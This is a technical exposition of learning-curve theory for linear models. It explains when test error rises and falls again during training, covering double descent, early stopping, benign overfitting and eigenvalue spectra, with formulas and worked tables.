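All these results assume infinitely many weights and infinitely small steps. Sollich calculated the leading correction for finite N and found that the infinite-size formula for the final error is a good approximation once N is well above a critical size, which is below 5 whenever α is under 0.8 or over 1.72. The model has to be larger when α is closer to 1, and at α = 0.99 the bound on the critical size is 100. Finite models also have a somewhat wider spread of eigenvalues, so their slowest directions learn more slowly than expected from the relaxation time.

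Step size matters more for the shape of the curve. Sollich and Barber (1996), in *Online learning from finite training sets*, took the 1992 calculation as their baseline and solved the case where the student learns from one randomly chosen training example at a time. In the limit of small steps, at α = 0.7 with a noise variance of 0.1 and almost no weight decay, the test error dips and then rises, as Krogh and Hertz predicted. Larger steps make the weights jitter, which removes the dip but leaves the final error essentially unchanged. Simulations with only 50 weights agreed closely with the theory. A test curve without a dip therefore doesn't prove that the student has avoided fitting noise, because its steps may have been too large to pass through the good solution on the way.

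### One rise, and no second fall

Krogh and Hertz predicted the critical point at α = 1 and the rise in test error over time. Their equations also rule out a second fall that lasts to the end of training, because without weight decay the test error can only rise once t exceeds the SNR. Random starting weights delay that point by a factor of 1 + w₀² on average.

Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, attribute this to the assumption, shared by much of the later theory, that noise is equally strong along all directions. Under that assumption, noise increases the error most along the directions the student learns last. The error could fall late in training only if the quickly learned directions were noisy and the slowly learned ones relatively free of noise.

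The 1991 view of nonlinear networks was also more pessimistic than later experience justified. In the weight-decay paper, Krogh and Hertz argued that a network with fewer examples than weights should not be expected to generalise well, and noted that this agreed with the folklore of the time. They were right for a linear student with isotropic inputs and an equally spread teacher, because the frozen directions alone contribute 1 − α to the test error. But their claim describes VGG poorly, since VGG works well with roughly a hundred times as many parameters as training images.

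A second fall in error during training had appeared in print by then, in Chauvin's *Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks*, which comes just before Krogh and Hertz's 1990 paper in the same conference volume. Chauvin's linear network learns to recover a clean signal from a noisy input, and the validation examples (a separate set for measuring error) are noisier than the training examples. In a case with two directions, the network learns one about five times as fast as the other. The weight along the fast direction starts at zero and soon overshoots the best value for the validation set, so the error falls and then rises. The weight along the slow direction starts too high and keeps moving down towards its best value long after the fast one has settled, so the total error falls again.

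The error had a minimum, a maximum and another minimum when the slow direction's starting value was between 0.6 and 0.8, but only a single minimum when it was 0.4 or less. Chauvin then trained linear and nonlinear networks to label speech sounds and saw several minima and maxima in all cases, as long as training went on far longer than usual and the starting weights varied enough. Occasionally a late minimum was deeper than the first.

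## What decides how large the rise is?

In the linear model with isotropic inputs, how far test error rises depends on the sample ratio α and the SNR. Krogh and Hertz had already found that the rise is largest at α = 1. Advani and Saxe asked how large it is at other values of α, and why it is so small in models far larger than their training sets. Their analysis first appeared in 2017, and the journal version, with Haim Sompolinsky as third author, was published in 2020.

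Large rises come from directions with tiny but nonzero eigenvalues, so the size of the rise depends on how many such directions the training set has.

### Why tiny eigenvalues appear at α = 1

Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, all the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (√α − 1)² and (√α + 1)². The lower edge is zero only at α = 1, because the training examples overlap.

The examples have an average squared length of 1. When there are far fewer examples than dimensions, random examples are almost perpendicular, so each nearly has its own direction, with an eigenvalue near 1. At α = 0.1, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between 0.47 and 1.73.

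Overlap between examples makes some eigenvalues small. Take two examples of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9 between them. The eigenvalue is 1.9 along their sum and 0.1 along their difference, because the data barely vary along the difference. As P grows towards N, more of each new example lies in the span of the earlier ones, and small eigenvalues like this become common.

At α = 1, the share of eigenvalues below a small ε is about 2√ε/π. With 300 weights, about 19 directions therefore have an eigenvalue below 0.01, and about two have one below 0.0001. As α increases past 1, each further example adds variance along the same N directions, so the smallest eigenvalue moves away from zero again.

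The law is exact only for infinitely large models, but its predictions matched both training and test error in Advani and Saxe's simulations with 300 weights. Those simulations used Gaussian inputs, though the law also holds for other inputs with independent components, as long as extreme values are rare. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that the law applies rigorously only to such independent data, and that the curvature of trained neural networks has a wider spread of eigenvalues than the law predicts.

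### The error at the end of training

When α is below 1, the final test error has three parts. The frozen directions contribute 1 − α, the noise floor contributes 1/SNR, and the rest comes from noise the student has fitted along the directions it learns.

The absorbed noise depends on the length of the part of each training example that is perpendicular to all the other training examples. Suppose that noise has raised one training answer by 0.3. To fit that error without spoiling the fit to the other examples, the weights have to move along the example's perpendicular part. If that part is short, the weights have to move a long way to change the prediction by 0.3, and the student ends up far from the teacher.

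The other P − 1 examples occupy P − 1 dimensions, which leaves N − P + 1 for the private part. An example of squared length 1, spread evenly over N dimensions, therefore has a private part with a squared length of about 1 − α. Fitting its noise adds (noise variance)/(1 − α) to the squared gap between student and teacher. Adding this up over P examples and dividing by N gives α/((1 − α)·SNR), in units of the teacher's weight variance. Together with the other two parts, this makes

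final test error = (1 − α) + 1/(SNR·(1 − α)), for α below 1

Above α = 1 there are no frozen directions, and the argument works with weights and examples swapped. Each weight multiplies a list of P input values, one per example. Only the part of that list that is perpendicular to the lists of the other weights carries information about this weight alone, and its squared length is about α − 1. The absorbed noise is then 1/((α − 1)·SNR), and adding the noise floor gives

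final test error = α/((α − 1)·SNR), for α above 1

Both formulas go to infinity at α = 1. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives an exact formula for the average error with Gaussian inputs and models of any finite size. With 300 weights and 150 examples at an SNR of 5, this formula gives 0.901, and the infinite-size formula gives 0.900. The exact average is infinite when P is N − 1, N or N + 1. Any one training set still gives a finite error, but occasionally an example has almost no private part, and the errors in these cases are large enough to make the average infinite.

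### What training to the end costs

The lowest test error during training is harder to calculate, because a single stopping time cannot suit every direction. Advani and Saxe use ridge regression at its best strength, γ = 1/SNR, as a stand-in. It leaves an error of 1/(1 + λ·SNR) along each direction, which is the least that stopping could achieve if every direction had its own stopping time. Averaging this over the Marchenko-Pastur law and adding the noise floor gives

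lowest test error = ½ × [1 − α − γ + √((α + γ − 1)² + 4γ)] + γ

If the teacher's weights, the inputs and the noise are all Gaussian, no method has a lower average test error than ridge regression with the best penalty. At an SNR of 5, Advani and Saxe found that gradient descent with the best single stopping time came within 3% of that error at every α.

The table shows results for an SNR of 5, where a student with all weights at zero has a test error of 1.2. The third column gives the average final error from noise along the directions the student learns.

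| α | Frozen directions | Noise error per learned direction | Lowest test error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.22 | 1.118 | 1.122 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2.00 | 0.600 | 2.100 |
| 1 | none | infinite | 0.558 | infinite |
| 2 | none | 0.20 | 0.348 | 0.400 |

When a student has ten times as many weights as examples, training to the end raises its error only from 1.118 to 1.122. With about 10% more weights than examples (α = 0.9), the error more than triples and ends well above that of an untrained student.

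Advani and Saxe name two features that protect large models. The frozen directions absorb no noise however long training lasts, and the gap between zero and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue limits the noise along the remaining directions. In a rough comparison using the table, the two contribute equally. Between α = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the total absorbed noise falls from 1.8 to 0.022, a factor of 81, because the share of directions that the student learns and the noise per learned direction each fall by a factor of 9.

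Frozen directions protect the model from fitting noise, but they also prevent it from learning the signal in those directions. At α = 0.1, even the best possible student has an error of 1.118, only 7% below that of the untrained student. Training such a model indefinitely is safe mainly because it can learn so little. The isotropic theory therefore explains why huge models need not get much worse with long training, but not why they often predict well.

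The SNR matters as much as α. Hastie and colleagues show that if the SNR is 1 or less, an overparameterised student trained to the end always does worse than an untrained one. If the SNR is above 1, the trained student does better only when α is below 1 − 1/SNR, which is 0.8 at an SNR of 5 and 0.99 at an SNR of 100. At an SNR of 1 and α = 0.1, the error starts at 2, could fall to about 1.95 and ends at 2.01, so the final rise is small but cancels the student's entire gain.

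### Starting weights

These figures assume that the student's weights start at zero. Random starting weights whose variance is w₀² times that of the teacher's weights multiply the variance of what the student has to learn by 1 + w₀². In the formula for the lowest error, the square bracket is then multiplied by 1 + w₀², and the γ inside it becomes γ/(1 + w₀²). The last term, the noise floor γ, stays the same.

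When the noise is weak, Advani and Saxe find that the effect depends on which side of α = 1 the student is on:

- For α below 1, the lowest error is approximately (1 + w₀²)(1 − α) + 1/SNR, so it grows in proportion to 1 + w₀². The starting weights along frozen directions never go away.
- At α = 1, it is approximately √((1 + w₀²)/SNR) + 1/SNR. There are no frozen directions, but some are so slow that training has to stop before it has erased their starting values.
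- For α above 1, it is approximately α/((α − 1)·SNR), which does not depend on w₀ at all.

At an SNR of 100, the full formula gives these lowest errors:

| α | Start from zero | Starting weights as large as the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 1.020 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.147 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

When data is scarce, the starting weights can matter more than the stopping time. At an SNR of 5 and α = 0.5, a student with starting weights as large as the teacher's has a test error of at least 1.35 at every stopping time, which is worse than leaving all the weights at zero. Advani and Saxe therefore recommend combining small starting weights with early stopping.

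### The peak against model size

The same final errors, plotted against the number of weights for a fixed training set, show model-wise double descent. The name comes from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. In one experiment, they passed 10,000 images of handwritten digits through a set of fixed random waves and fitted a linear model to the outputs, using the minimum-norm solution whenever an exact fit existed. As they added waves, the test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 waves, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more waves, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum.

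Their explanation is that a larger model has more exact fits to choose from, so the smallest of these can have smaller weights. When they fitted ten points on a line, the weights had a norm of about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000. In the isotropic linear model, the student's sum of squared weights at the end of training, divided by the teacher's, is α + α/(SNR·(1 − α)). At an SNR of 5 this is 2.7 at α = 0.9, 0.7 at α = 0.5 and 0.12 at α = 0.1.

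Smaller weights do not make the largest model the best one, though. Hastie and colleagues show that in the isotropic model the final error past the threshold either falls towards that of an untrained student or, if the SNR is above 1, dips below it and then climbs back towards it. The student with the lowest final error has fewer weights than examples. Large models can have the lowest error only if the data are different.

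One possibility is that small models leave out useful inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Xu study a teacher that uses 100 input variables and a student that sees a random selection of them. In their example there are 40 training examples and the SNR is 25. For students of different sizes, their formula gives:

| Variables the student sees | Average final test error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
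| 42 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

Variables missing from the student model act as extra noise in the answers, so adding one turns some of that noise into signal. The full model is the best here, although it has two and a half times as many weights as examples. But if the most useful variables are added first, the best model has no more weights than examples.

The teacher may instead rely on directions along which the inputs vary strongly. Hastie and colleagues analyse inputs that are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, so each additional input gives more information about them. In natural versions of this setup, the final error falls steadily as the model grows past the threshold.

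### The peak grows with training time

The peak in test error at α = 1 grows with training time and becomes infinite only in the limit of infinite training. Advani and Saxe plot the error against α at five training times, for 100 weights and an SNR of 5, and the peak is taller at each later time. Its height follows from the Marchenko-Pastur law. By time t, the student has fitted noise mainly in directions with eigenvalues above 1/t, and at α = 1 this noise adds about (0.66√t − 0.5)/SNR to the test error. Training four times as long therefore roughly doubles the noise's contribution. In the limit of large models, the test error at α = 1 is 0.58 at t = 5, 0.78 at t = 20, 1.09 at t = 50, 1.46 at t = 100 and 4.29 at t = 1,000. At α = 0.5, the error settles at 0.90 by t = 100.

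The height of the peak in a published plot depends partly on how long training ran. At time t, the error is still changing noticeably only where α is within about 2/√t of 1, which is between 0.8 and 1.2 at t = 100.

Bodin and Macris found the same development in a model with a fixed layer of random nonlinear units and a trained linear layer on top. At the interpolation threshold, the test error first passes through a minimum, and the spike appears only after a definite training time. If every student stops training when its test error is lowest, there is no peak. The lowest errors in the table above fall steadily as α passes through 1.

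A teacher with no signal isolates the effect of noise. *Unified Dynamics of Training, Learning, and Inference in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that in this case, with small enough steps, no step of gradient descent lowers the average test error, because there is only noise to learn. Stopping early limits fitting along the small-eigenvalue directions that produce the peak.

The peak also appears outside machine learning. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed weekly maps of sea surface temperature, with 44,219 points each, from a small number of sensors. They described each map as a mixture of 100 typical patterns and estimated the mixture by least squares. In most of the set-ups with a spike, the error peaked at about 100 sensors, one per pattern, which is a common choice in the field. They attribute the spike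 to small eigenvalues, which magnify measurement noise and any part of the map that the 100 patterns leave out. A ridge-type penalty removed the spike.

### When fitting the noise does no harm

An overparameterised student can sometimes fit every noisy training label exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for the minimum-norm solution, whether this happens depends on how the variance of the inputs is spread over directions.

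Write v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on for the true variances of the inputs along their perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. (The eigenvalues λ describe one training set, whereas these describe the source of the data.) After setting aside the k strongest directions, there are two ways to count how many of the others matter:

r_k = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)

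R_k = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

If M directions remain and all have the same variance, both counts equal M. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of P. As long as k* is well below P, the absorbed noise adds to the final test error, up to constant factors,

noise variance × (k*/P + P/R_k*)

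The term k*/P is the usual error from estimating k* weights from P examples. The term P/R_k* is the error from fitting the rest of the noise with the weak directions, which is small when there are far more of these than examples. The student must also learn the signal, which requires r₀ to be small compared with P. Bartlett and colleagues call the overfitting benign if r₀/P, k*/P and P/R_k* all go to zero as the training set grows.

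For example, suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions with variance 1 each, and a million weak directions with variance 0.0001 each. The teacher uses only the strong directions. The signal in the answers has variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.2.

The weak part of each example has a squared length of about 100 and is almost perpendicular to the weak parts of all the others. The student can therefore fit an error of 1 in one training answer by moving its weights slightly along that example's weak part. This changes the student's prediction on a new input by only about 0.001, because the new input hardly overlaps with that weak part. Across all 1,000 examples, fitting the noise in this way adds about 0.0002 to the test error.

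For the strong directions, the weak ones act like a ridge penalty with γ = 100, as the nonlinear functions do in Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's kernel model. The strong eigenvalues are about 1,000, so the student learns about 1,000/1,100, or 91%, of each strong weight. The unlearned signal adds about 0.008 to the test error, and noise along the strong directions adds about 0.002. The final error is 0.21 and the noise floor is 0.20, so early stopping can reduce the error very little.

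Isotropic inputs can never satisfy all the conditions. With N equal variances, r₀ and R₀ are both N, which must be much larger than P to keep the noise from adding much test error, but much smaller than P for the model to learn the signal. The first row of the earlier table, at α = 0.1, shows the result: the noise adds little test error, but the model can't learn most of the signal.

Bartlett and colleagues find that few kinds of data are benign when the distribution is fixed and has infinitely many directions. Among variances that fall as a power of k, adjusted by a logarithm, the only benign ones fall like 1/k, with just enough logarithmic correction to keep their sum finite. Many more kinds are benign if the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. Even variances that fall exponentially are then benign if every direction also has a little extra variance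 of equal size. The total extra variance must be small compared with P, but not exponentially small.

*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) states the requirement more plainly: a few strong directions should contain most of the target, and the rest should be very numerous and have similar variance. It extends the result to exact fits that minimise measures of size other than the sum of squares. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) does the same, with conditions that reduce to r_k and R_k for the sum of squares.

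These results rely on the teacher being linear. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that if the true relation between inputs and answers is not linear, the minimum-norm solution generally does not approach the best linear rule, however much data there is. The student also fits the part of the answers that no linear rule can capture. Unlike independent noise, this part depends on the inputs, so it is not guaranteed to stay confined to the weak directions.

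## When does test error fall a second time?

Krogh and Hertz's equations rule out a second fall that lasts to the end of training, but they allow a short dip before t reaches the SNR. That dip doesn't happen when the inputs are isotropic and the noise is equally strong in every direction. The proof needs only the formula for the error along one direction and the Marchenko-Pastur law.

### Why the isotropic model has a single low point

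The error along a direction with eigenvalue λ is exp(−2λt) + (1 − exp(−λt))²/(λ·SNR). Half its slope, the rate at which it changes with t, is

exp(−λt)/SNR − (λ + 1/SNR) × exp(−2λt)

Averaging this over all directions gives half the slope of the test error. For a large model that means multiplying by the eigenvalue density ρ(λ) and integrating. Frozen directions have a slope of zero and drop out. One term fades at rate λ and the other at rate 2λ, and writing x for the rate in both turns the average into a single integral:

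half the slope = ∫ exp(−xt) ν(x) dx, with ν(x) = ρ(x)/SNR − ½ρ(x/2)(x/2 + 1/SNR)

The function ν doesn't depend on time, and its sign settles the question. Where both densities are positive, the subtracted term divided by the other one is

√((λ₊ − x/2)/(λ₊ − x)) × √((x/2 − λ₋)/(x − λ₋)) × (1 + x·SNR/2)

where λ₋ and λ₊ are the edges of the Marchenko-Pastur law. No factor ever decreases as x grows, and the last one always increases, so the ratio rises steadily. It starts at zero (or at 0.71 when α = 1) and grows without limit as x approaches λ₊. So ν is positive for small x and negative for large x, and it changes sign once, at some value x₀. With α = 1 and an SNR of 5, x₀ is about 0.16. If α is so far from 1 that the two densities don't overlap, ν is positive on the lower range and negative on the upper one, and any x₀ between them will do.

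Multiplying the integral by exp(x₀t), which is positive, doesn't change the sign of the slope, and the integrand becomes exp((x₀ − x)t) × ν(x). For x below x₀, ν is positive and the exponential grows with time. For x above x₀, ν is negative and the exponential shrinks. The product therefore increases throughout training and can pass through zero only once. Half the slope is −α at the start and positive late in training, so the test error has exactly one minimum, whatever the values of α and the SNR.

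Without noise, the test error never rises, so it cannot fall a second time. *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2026) shows this for every training set and every teacher, not just on average. In the isotropic model, the noise-free test error falls at a rate proportional to the sum of the student's squared errors on the training examples, which cannot be negative.

The single-minimum proof needs both equal noise and the shape of the Marchenko-Pastur density. Suppose a training set had 17 directions with λ = 2 and one with λ = 0.2, at an SNR of 5. The average error along these 18 directions falls to 0.1218 at t = 1.45, rises to 0.1224 at t = 2.2, falls to 0.1220 at t = 3.2 and then climbs to 0.15. The second fall is only a third of one percent, and random isotropic inputs don't produce eigenvalues like these, so a second fall large enough to matter must have another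 cause.

### A strong feature overfits while a weak one is still learning

In the isotropic model, small eigenvalues arise by chance in the training set. The P training examples vary little along some direction, but new examples vary as much along it as along any other, so a large noise error in the student's weight along that direction raises test error as much as an equal error in any other direction.

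The damage is smaller if the inputs vary less along that direction in new examples as well as old ones. With many examples, a feature (an input component that varies independently of the others) has an eigenvalue of about P times its variance. The noise error in its least-squares weight has variance (noise variance)/λ, as before. A new input multiplies that error by the feature's value, so the feature's variance cancels, and fitting the noise adds about (noise variance)/P to the test error for every feature, strong or weak. The student still learns a weak feature slowly, but learning it fully does not ruin the prediction.

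Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, build their account of the second fall on this. In their linear model, the test error above the noise floor is a sum with one term per feature, which for small steps is

s × exp(−2kt) + v × (1 − exp(−kt))²

Here s is the variance that the feature contributes to the answers, v is (noise variance)/P, and k is the speed of learning, which is the feature's variance times its step size. Each term falls from s to a minimum of sv/(s + v) and then rises to v. The sum of the terms can fall twice, even though each term falls only once.

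For example, suppose both features have v = 1. The strong feature has s = 1 and k = 1, and the weak one has s = 4 and k = 0.01, so the weak feature affects the answers more but takes a hundred times as long to learn.

| Training time t | Error, strong feature | Error, weak feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 3.94 | 4.44 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 3.77 | 4.67 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 3.28 | 4.28 |
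| 50 | 1.00 | 1.63 | 2.63 |
| 161 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| for ever | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The total error falls until t is about 0.8, while the student learns the strong feature. It then rises until about t = 3, because the student is fitting noise with the strong feature and has barely started on the weak one. It doesn't fall back below 4.44 until about t = 7.6. By t = 10 the strong feature's contribution to the error has levelled off, and later changes come from the weak feature. Stopping at the first minimum gives 2.5 times the error of stopping at the second, at t = 161.

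For test error to fall a second time, the model must first fit noise along the strong feature, which raises the error, and then learn signal along the weak feature, which lowers it.

Heckel and Yilmaz's illustration uses two features, one with a standard deviation of 1 and a teacher weight of 1.5, the other with a standard deviation of 0.15 and a teacher weight of 10. Each contributes a variance of 2.25 to the answers, but the student learns the first about 44 times as fast as the second.

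The second fall in Chauvin's two-direction network depended on starting the slow weight too high. Baldi and Chauvin gave a more general analysis in *Temporal Evolution of Generalization during Learning in Linear Networks* (1991). They showed that, for linear networks with n inputs and n outputs, validation error depends critically on the starting weights and the noise. Under simple assumptions, it has a single minimum during training if the starting weights are small enough. In other cases it can have up to n local minima of different depths, and it can stay nearly flat for a long time before moving again.

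### How visible is the bump?

The example leaves out the noise floor, which equals the noise variance, P times v. With v = 1 and 1,000 training examples, the floor is 1,000, and a rise from 4.44 to 4.67 on top of it would be too small to notice.

The bump is visible only if many strong directions overfit together. If each "feature" in the example stands for a group of 100 directions with the same speed, then v is 100 times the noise variance divided by P, and with 1,000 examples the floor is only 10. In general, fitting noise along all N directions adds at most N/P times the noise variance, so the bump can be a sizeable part of the total error only if the number of weights is comparable to the number of examples.

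Heckel and Yilmaz's theorem doesn't cover that case. It shows that the test error of gradient descent is close to a sum of U-shaped curves when there are far more examples than weights. Their bound on the difference also contains a factor that grows when the features' scales differ, and this factor is about 99 in their two-feature illustration. Any particular bump may well be smaller than the difference the bound allows, so the theorem supports the general picture better than it supports any one bump.

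A second fall in test error during training does not require overparameterisation, unlike the second fall as model size increases. The two-feature example has far more data points than weights.

### How far apart do the speeds have to be?

The sum of two U-shaped curves with minima at different times can have only one minimum. In *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, Olmin and Lindsten (2024) derive a necessary condition for a second fall in test error when the student has two directions to learn.

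Both curves fall until the fast one reaches its minimum, and both rise after the slow one reaches its minimum, so their sum can only change direction between the two minima. Each curve is convex (it bends upwards) from the start until some time after its minimum. While both are convex, the slope of the sum can only increase, so it passes through zero once and the sum has one low point. A second fall therefore requires the fast curve to start levelling off before the slow one reaches its minimum.

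Write r for the share of the least-squares answer that is overshoot, so that the student's best value is 1 − r of the way to the least-squares answer. The fast curve has its minimum when a fraction r of the learning remains, and it stops being convex when r/2 remains. For a student that starts from zero with the same step size for all weights, the condition is

ln(2/r for the fast direction) ≤ (ratio of eigenvalues, fast to slow) × ln(1/r for the slow direction)

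In Olmin and Lindsten's simulations, the fast answer is half overshoot and the slow one is 80% overshoot. With these values, test error can fall a second time only if the fast direction's eigenvalue is at least 6.2 times the slow direction's.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the example above, r is 1/2 for the strong feature and 1/5 for the weak one, and the condition would allow the two to have equal speeds. But the error along the strong feature never rises faster than 0.25 per unit of time, while the error along the weak one initially falls at a rate of 8k. The total error can therefore rise only if the strong feature is at least about 29 times as fast as the weak one.

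Olmin and Lindsten found that at the other extreme, when the eigenvalues differ greatly, one curve tends to dominate the sum and hide the second fall. They had to duplicate one of the two weights, giving ten in total, to make the pattern visible in their plots. Their derivation also assumes enough examples for the training inputs to reflect the true variances, so, like Heckel and Yilmaz's theorem, it doesn't cover overparameterised students.

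The condition for a second fall is looser in a linear network with two layers of weights. There, the learning speed along a direction also depends on how strongly the inputs along it predict the answers. A weight that starts near zero can learn slowly at first and then speed up. This gives test error another way to fall a second time, because the fast direction can reach its best point when the slow one has barely started learning. Plain linear regression has no such slow start, because each gap shrinks fastest at the beginning.

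### Making the low points coincide

If test error falls a second time because the features' error curves reach their low points at different times, changing how fast the features are learned should remove the second fall. Heckel and Yilmaz give each feature its own step size and derive the best one for any planned number of steps T. This step size leaves a fraction v/(s + v) of the feature's least-squares answer unlearned after T steps, which is the point where its error curve is lowest.

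In the example, this means learning half of the strong feature's answer and four fifths of the weak one's. The strong feature reaches its target at t = 0.69 if its speed stays at 1. For the weak feature to reach its target at the same time, its speed must rise from 0.01 to 2.32, which requires a step size 232 times as large. The total error then falls to 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.30 and rises afterwards without falling again. With equal step sizes, the best single stopping time gave an error of 1.80.

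Test error falls a second time when the student learns features at very different speeds and no single stopping time suits all of them. Training past the rise in test error brings it back down, but aligning the times at which each feature's error is lowest reduces it further, so the second fall isn't something to aim for.

The exact remedy requires the variance of each feature, the teacher's weight on it and the noise variance. Nobody knows these in practice, so Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning the step sizes by trial instead. In an overparameterised model, unequal step sizes also change which exact fit gradient descent reaches. It minimises the sum of squared weights after dividing each square by its step size, so a weight of a given size adds less to the sum if its feature has a larger step size. Whether this helps depends on which features have large teacher weights.

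### Noise that spares the weak directions

Stephenson and Lee keep the isotropic inputs but assume that noise affects only the directions of the training set whose eigenvalue is above average. The earlier formula still gives the error along each direction, but its noise term is zero along the directions without noise.

At α = 1, about 39% of the directions are noisy, but none of them has a small eigenvalue, so the noise they absorb by the end of training is only 0.218/SNR. It would be infinite if all directions were equally noisy. The student also keeps learning signal along the weak directions for a very long time, with no noise there to offset the gain.

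For noise with 2.5 times the variance of the teacher's weights, an SNR of 0.4, the formula gives the following errors (leaving out the noise in new answers):

| Training time t | Test error, α = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.58 |
| for ever | 0.54 |

The second fall is slow, because the remaining signal shrinks only as 1/√t.

Stephenson and Lee find four kinds of behaviour, depending on the noise and on α. Evaluating their formula at α = 1 gives rough boundaries for three of them. If the noise variance is less than about 1.8 times the variance of the teacher's weights, the test error falls throughout training and there is no reason to stop early. Between about 1.8 and 3.5 times, the error falls, rises, then falls to a new low, so stopping at the first low point is a mistake. Above about 3.5 times, the error still falls a second time, but not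 as far as the first low point, so early stopping works as usual. The fourth kind occurs away from α = 1 and follows the familiar pattern, where the error falls, rises and levels off.

A tiny increase in noise across the lower boundary makes early stopping much worse. Just below the boundary, the test error has no low point before the end of training, where it is 0.39. Just above it, a shallow dip appears at about t = 1.1, and a rule that stops at the first low point will stop there, with an error of 0.64.

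In this model, test error falls a second time only near α = 1, because only there does the student learn some directions much more slowly than the noisy ones. At α = 0.1, the slowest direction that the student learns at all takes less than four times as long as the fastest. The second fall also occurs in slightly overparameterised students, since the formula changes gradually as α drops below 1, but not in students with many more weights than examples.

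The model's weak point is its assumption about noise. Errors in the answers that are independent of the inputs affect all directions of the training set equally, as in the derivation for plain linear regression. Stephenson and Lee instead assume noise that is correlated across examples and affects directions that depend on the eigenvalues of the whole training set. They acknowledge that which noise model suits neural networks is an open problem. Their calculation shows that noise in the quickly learned directions is enough for a second fall, but it doesn't explain how the noise would get there.

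### Fewer examples than weights

Most of the results so far need plenty of examples, or α close to 1. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, analyse a model that allows any ratio of examples to weights. The teacher computes its answers from hidden variables that all have the same variance. The student sees the same variables after a fixed transformation, which in the simplest case shrinks one group of them and leaves the other alone. The shrunken group matters as much for the answers as the other, but the student learns it much more slowly. If the student's version of the weak group has 1/100 of the strong group's scale, its learning is 10,000 times as slow, because speed depends on variance. (A figure caption in the paper gives the ratio as 100, but its formulas multiply time by the square of the scale.)

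Pezeshki and colleagues derive a formula for the error at any time by approximating gradient descent at time t with ridge regression whose penalty is proportional to 1/t, a correspondence that Ali and colleagues studied. They then apply the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data. The method is not rigorous, but they report that the predictions agreed with their simulations.

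Suppose the answers contain no noise, the two groups are equally large, and their scales are very far apart. Early in training, the student learns only the strong group. The weak group's contribution to the answers acts as noise with half of their total variance, because the student hasn't yet changed the weights for that group. The formulas for isotropic inputs then apply to the strong group alone, with an SNR of 1.

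| α | First low point | Strong group fully trained | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.13 | 0.23 |

The errors are fractions of the answers' variance, so an untrained student has an error of 1. The first low point is for the best ridge penalty, and gradient descent with a single stopping time does only slightly worse. The last column comes from a formula for the final error in *Gradient Flow in the Gaussian Covariate Model* (Bodin and Macris, 2022).

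Every student in the table is overparameterised, and those with α above one half show a large second fall even though the answers contain no noise. Before the student learns the weak group, the strong weights adjust to fit that group's contribution to the training answers, which is ordinary overfitting and raises the test error. As the student learns the weak group, this contribution, which had acted as noise, disappears from the training errors, and the strong weights move back towards the teacher's. For two groups, the final error is 2(1 − α) times the error on the middle plateau.

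Test error does not fall a second time when α is below one half. There are then fewer examples than strong features, so the strong features alone can fit all the training answers exactly. Once they do, the training error is zero and the student has no remaining error from which to learn the weak features. A second fall in a heavily overparameterised model of this kind therefore requires fewer strong features than examples, however many weak features there are.

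Whether it is better to stop early or train to the end also depends on α. At α = 0.75, the test error at the end of training is about the same as at the first low point. Below 0.75, stopping early gives lower error. At α = 0.9, training to the end gives less than a third of the error at the first low point.

Real noise can make test error rise again after its second fall, because the weak group has its own small eigenvalues. At α = 0.9, noise with a tenth of the variance of the clean answers raises the plateau to 1.35. Test error starts at 1.10, falls to roughly 0.85 and rises to this plateau. It then falls to roughly 0.74 as the student learns the weak group, and climbs back to 1.35 as the student fits noise along that group's slowest directions. The second dip is now the best place to stop, and training to the end loses everything the student gained there.

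Stephenson and Lee's conclusion that a second fall requires a minimum amount of noise holds for isotropic inputs. If the inputs vary on different scales, the unlearned part of the signal can take the place of noise.

Weight decay changes what the student learns from such data. Pezeshki and colleagues map the error against training time and the strength of the weight decay penalty, for feature scales that differ by a factor of 100. With a strong penalty, the student learns the strong features without overfitting them. A medium penalty gives a single U-shaped curve, because the student overfits the strong features but the penalty stops it from learning the weak ones. The student learns both groups, and the error falls a second time, only when the penalty is weak.

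### More than two scales

Bodin and Macris's formula for the whole training curve covers linear regression with any input variances and any division of the signal among the inputs. They assume that the model is very large and that certain averages over random matrices converge to fixed values in the limit. They support the convergence assumption with simulations rather than a proof.

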